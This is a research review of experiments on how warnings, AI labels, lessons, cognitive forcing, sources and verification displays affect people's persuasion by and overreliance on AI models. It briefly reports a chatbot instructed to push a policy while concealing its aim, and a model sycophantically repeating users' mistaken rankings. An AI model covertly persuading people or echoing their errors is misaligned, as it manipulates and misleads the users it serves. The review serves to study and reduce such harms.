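A short warning roughly halved how much language models shifted people's political views in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Before talking to a model, some participants read that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. These participants' views shifted 48% less than the others' did, with a likely range of 37% to 60%. The absolute reduction was modest, at 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale in an experiment on housing policy and about 3 points in one on 15 other political questions. Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection.

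Participants' general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion, but someone can still trust AI in general while resisting everything it writes in one conversation. The experiments didn't compare true arguments with false ones, so they can't show whether people became better at telling them apart.

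People can resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. They told the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

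Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22% of participants gave up the belief completely, compared with 34% without a warning. Participants who read this warning also wrote more and argued more, so they were still able to object to the model's prose. But the model was probably right, and objecting helped them keep a mistaken belief.

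A milder note, which described AI systems as helpful tools that may be biased despite their makers' efforts, had no detectable effect. People seem to respond more to a reason to suspect the source than to a general reminder that it can make mistakes. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites a study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings that AI can be wrong lowered trust in the system but did not reduce reliance on particular misleading articles.

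Warnings about motives don't always work either. In *Just the facts*, some participants learned that the model would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, only about 1.8 less than in the standard conversation. The analysis favoured no real difference, but within the margin of error, the warning could have reduced the standard effect by up to about six points, or roughly half. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias did weaken accurate corrections. Ideally, a warning would weaken one-sided political arguments without doing this.

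### AI labels

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would take and an order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

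The label probably failed because nearly all participants, at least 98% in every group, already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions said they had counterargued more, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it couldn't have adapted its writing to the group. These results are good evidence that people can resist fluent text when they have a reason to. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring opinions, so they can't establish that it caused the smaller shift. They also didn't test whether people rejected weak arguments more than strong ones.

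Labels made little difference even when they told readers something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. Of those given the AI label, 95% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those told nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 either way. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was.

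Readers may have given the polish as much weight as they would in human writing, as Maynard and Kubsch fear, or the polish may have had little effect in the first place. Gallegos and colleagues did not test a rough version of the messages, so we can't tell which. Their label also called the model an expert, which may have offset any loss of trust.

Other studies have found that labels do harm credibility. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person, especially when the person was said to be an expert. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, even when a person had written them. The label lowered belief in true headlines too, so its effect was general distrust.

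### Lessons

A lesson can teach people how to check an answer, which a short warning can't do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, including why a fluent answer may be wrong. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of the suggestions left out information it needed to answer well.

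Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor suggestions and 74% of the good ones, while other pupils accepted 67% and 79%. The gap between good and poor suggestions was about 23 points with the workshop and 12 without, though the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the workshop improved how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. Pupils who had attended were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after using a poor suggestion (59% compared with 28%).

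These are signs of better judgment, not just less trust, but the study was small, and whole classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random. Of the pupils who attended, 27 were absent for the test. The workshop also combined advice about fluency with practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers, so we can't tell which part helped.

Teaching people about AI has limits, as the trial of AI-trained doctors who received flawed advice also suggests. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that teaching people about AI and prompting improved the advice they got, because the model copied fewer of their mistaken rankings. But its answers still repeated some of their errors, and their final work was worse when this happened.

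### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's advice, for example by making people answer before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants either answered first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

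When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. People without AI did so 49% of the time, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the overall score by almost five points. It rose by only one, from 56% to 57%, which suggests that people did roughly five points worse when the AI was right. Their judgment probably still improved, since they gained much more when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected some useful advice.

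The advice consisted of ingredient names and figures, so fluent prose can't explain why people overrelied on it. Participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from these designs than other people did.

Later results vary with the task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI-assisted writing with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Asking participants to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan before they reviewed its draft reduced overreliance more than asking what would happen if a step changed, and doing both did not help further. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also reports that, across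 five other studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, as would be expected if people weigh the effort of checking.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both how often people followed bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. They had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone before seeing GPT-4o's advice. Some then saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some as guidance that didn't state the answer. These changes reduced overreliance, but they mostly made people rely less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people became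 more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

A model can also express doubt in ordinary words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people are less likely to follow a wrong answer that begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. Hedging every answer could lower trust but would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For that, the model would have to hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they simulated such a model.

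### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers, each accompanied by an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

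| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they improved people's judgment rather than simply lowering trust.

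The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

Readers who don't open an answer's sources may still treat them as a reason to trust it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and added citations to some of the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions, although relevant citations increased trust further. Participants checked citations for fewer than 10% of the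 answers that had any, even though hovering over a citation number to see a web address counted as checking. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked the ones they already doubted.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was self-contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. ChatGPT wrote all the explanations in the same style, so some readers were checking the content of fluent text.

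Most readers accepted the contradictory answers anyway, and lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well because the evidence against each answer was in the explanation itself. This is some of the better evidence that people don't scrutinise what they read, but it doesn't show that fluency was the reason, since readers might have missed contradictions in clumsy prose just as often. The comparison is also rough because the researchers used contradictions already in the explanations instead of adding them at random, so the questions differed too.

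### A display of verified claims

The largest improvement in judgment came from a display that told readers how many of a text's claims had supporting evidence. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 people each read three short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had an AI label, one had the display, with entries such as "5/5 Claims Verified", and one had neither. With the display, people rated true texts at 8.08 and invented ones at 3.93.

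The researchers made the display always correct, so participants could have scored well by reading only the display. The result shows that people will use a clear signal of evidence, but not that they became better at evaluating prose. A working version would also need to be accurate, and the researchers' automatic measure was only slightly better than guessing at separating true answers from false ones (an AUC of 0.54 on 200 answers, where guessing gives 0.5).

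Without any signal, participants rated the invented texts at 6.28 and the true ones at 5.78. The researchers took this to confirm a "Fluency Trap", in which readers take good prose for truth. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the sample was too small to show that readers can't distinguish true from invented text. The researchers had also excluded experts, and few other people could have recognised the invented details, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty", as false. The study didn't include a clumsily written version of the same inventions, so it can't separate the effect of fluency from that of ignorance.

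The topics make the comparison still weaker. Without a signal, the true text was always about quantum computing and the invented ones were about silk or matcha. With the AI label, it was the other way round. Suppose an unlabelled, invented text about quantum computing gets a rating of *a*, and that being about silk or matcha adds *t* points, being true adds *v* and having the label adds *l*. The four average ratings are then

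*a* + *t* = 6.28 (invented, no label),

*a* + *v* = 5.78 (true, no label),

*a* + *l* = 5.04 (invented, label), and

*a* + *t* + *v* + *l* = 6.70 (true, label).

The solution is *t* = 1.08, *v* = 0.58 and *l* = −0.16. On these assumptions, people found texts about silk and matcha more believable than texts about quantum computing, rated true texts slightly above invented ones and almost ignored the label. Four unknowns will nearly always fit four averages, so the fit doesn't show that readers could tell true texts from invented ones, but the study can't rule that out.
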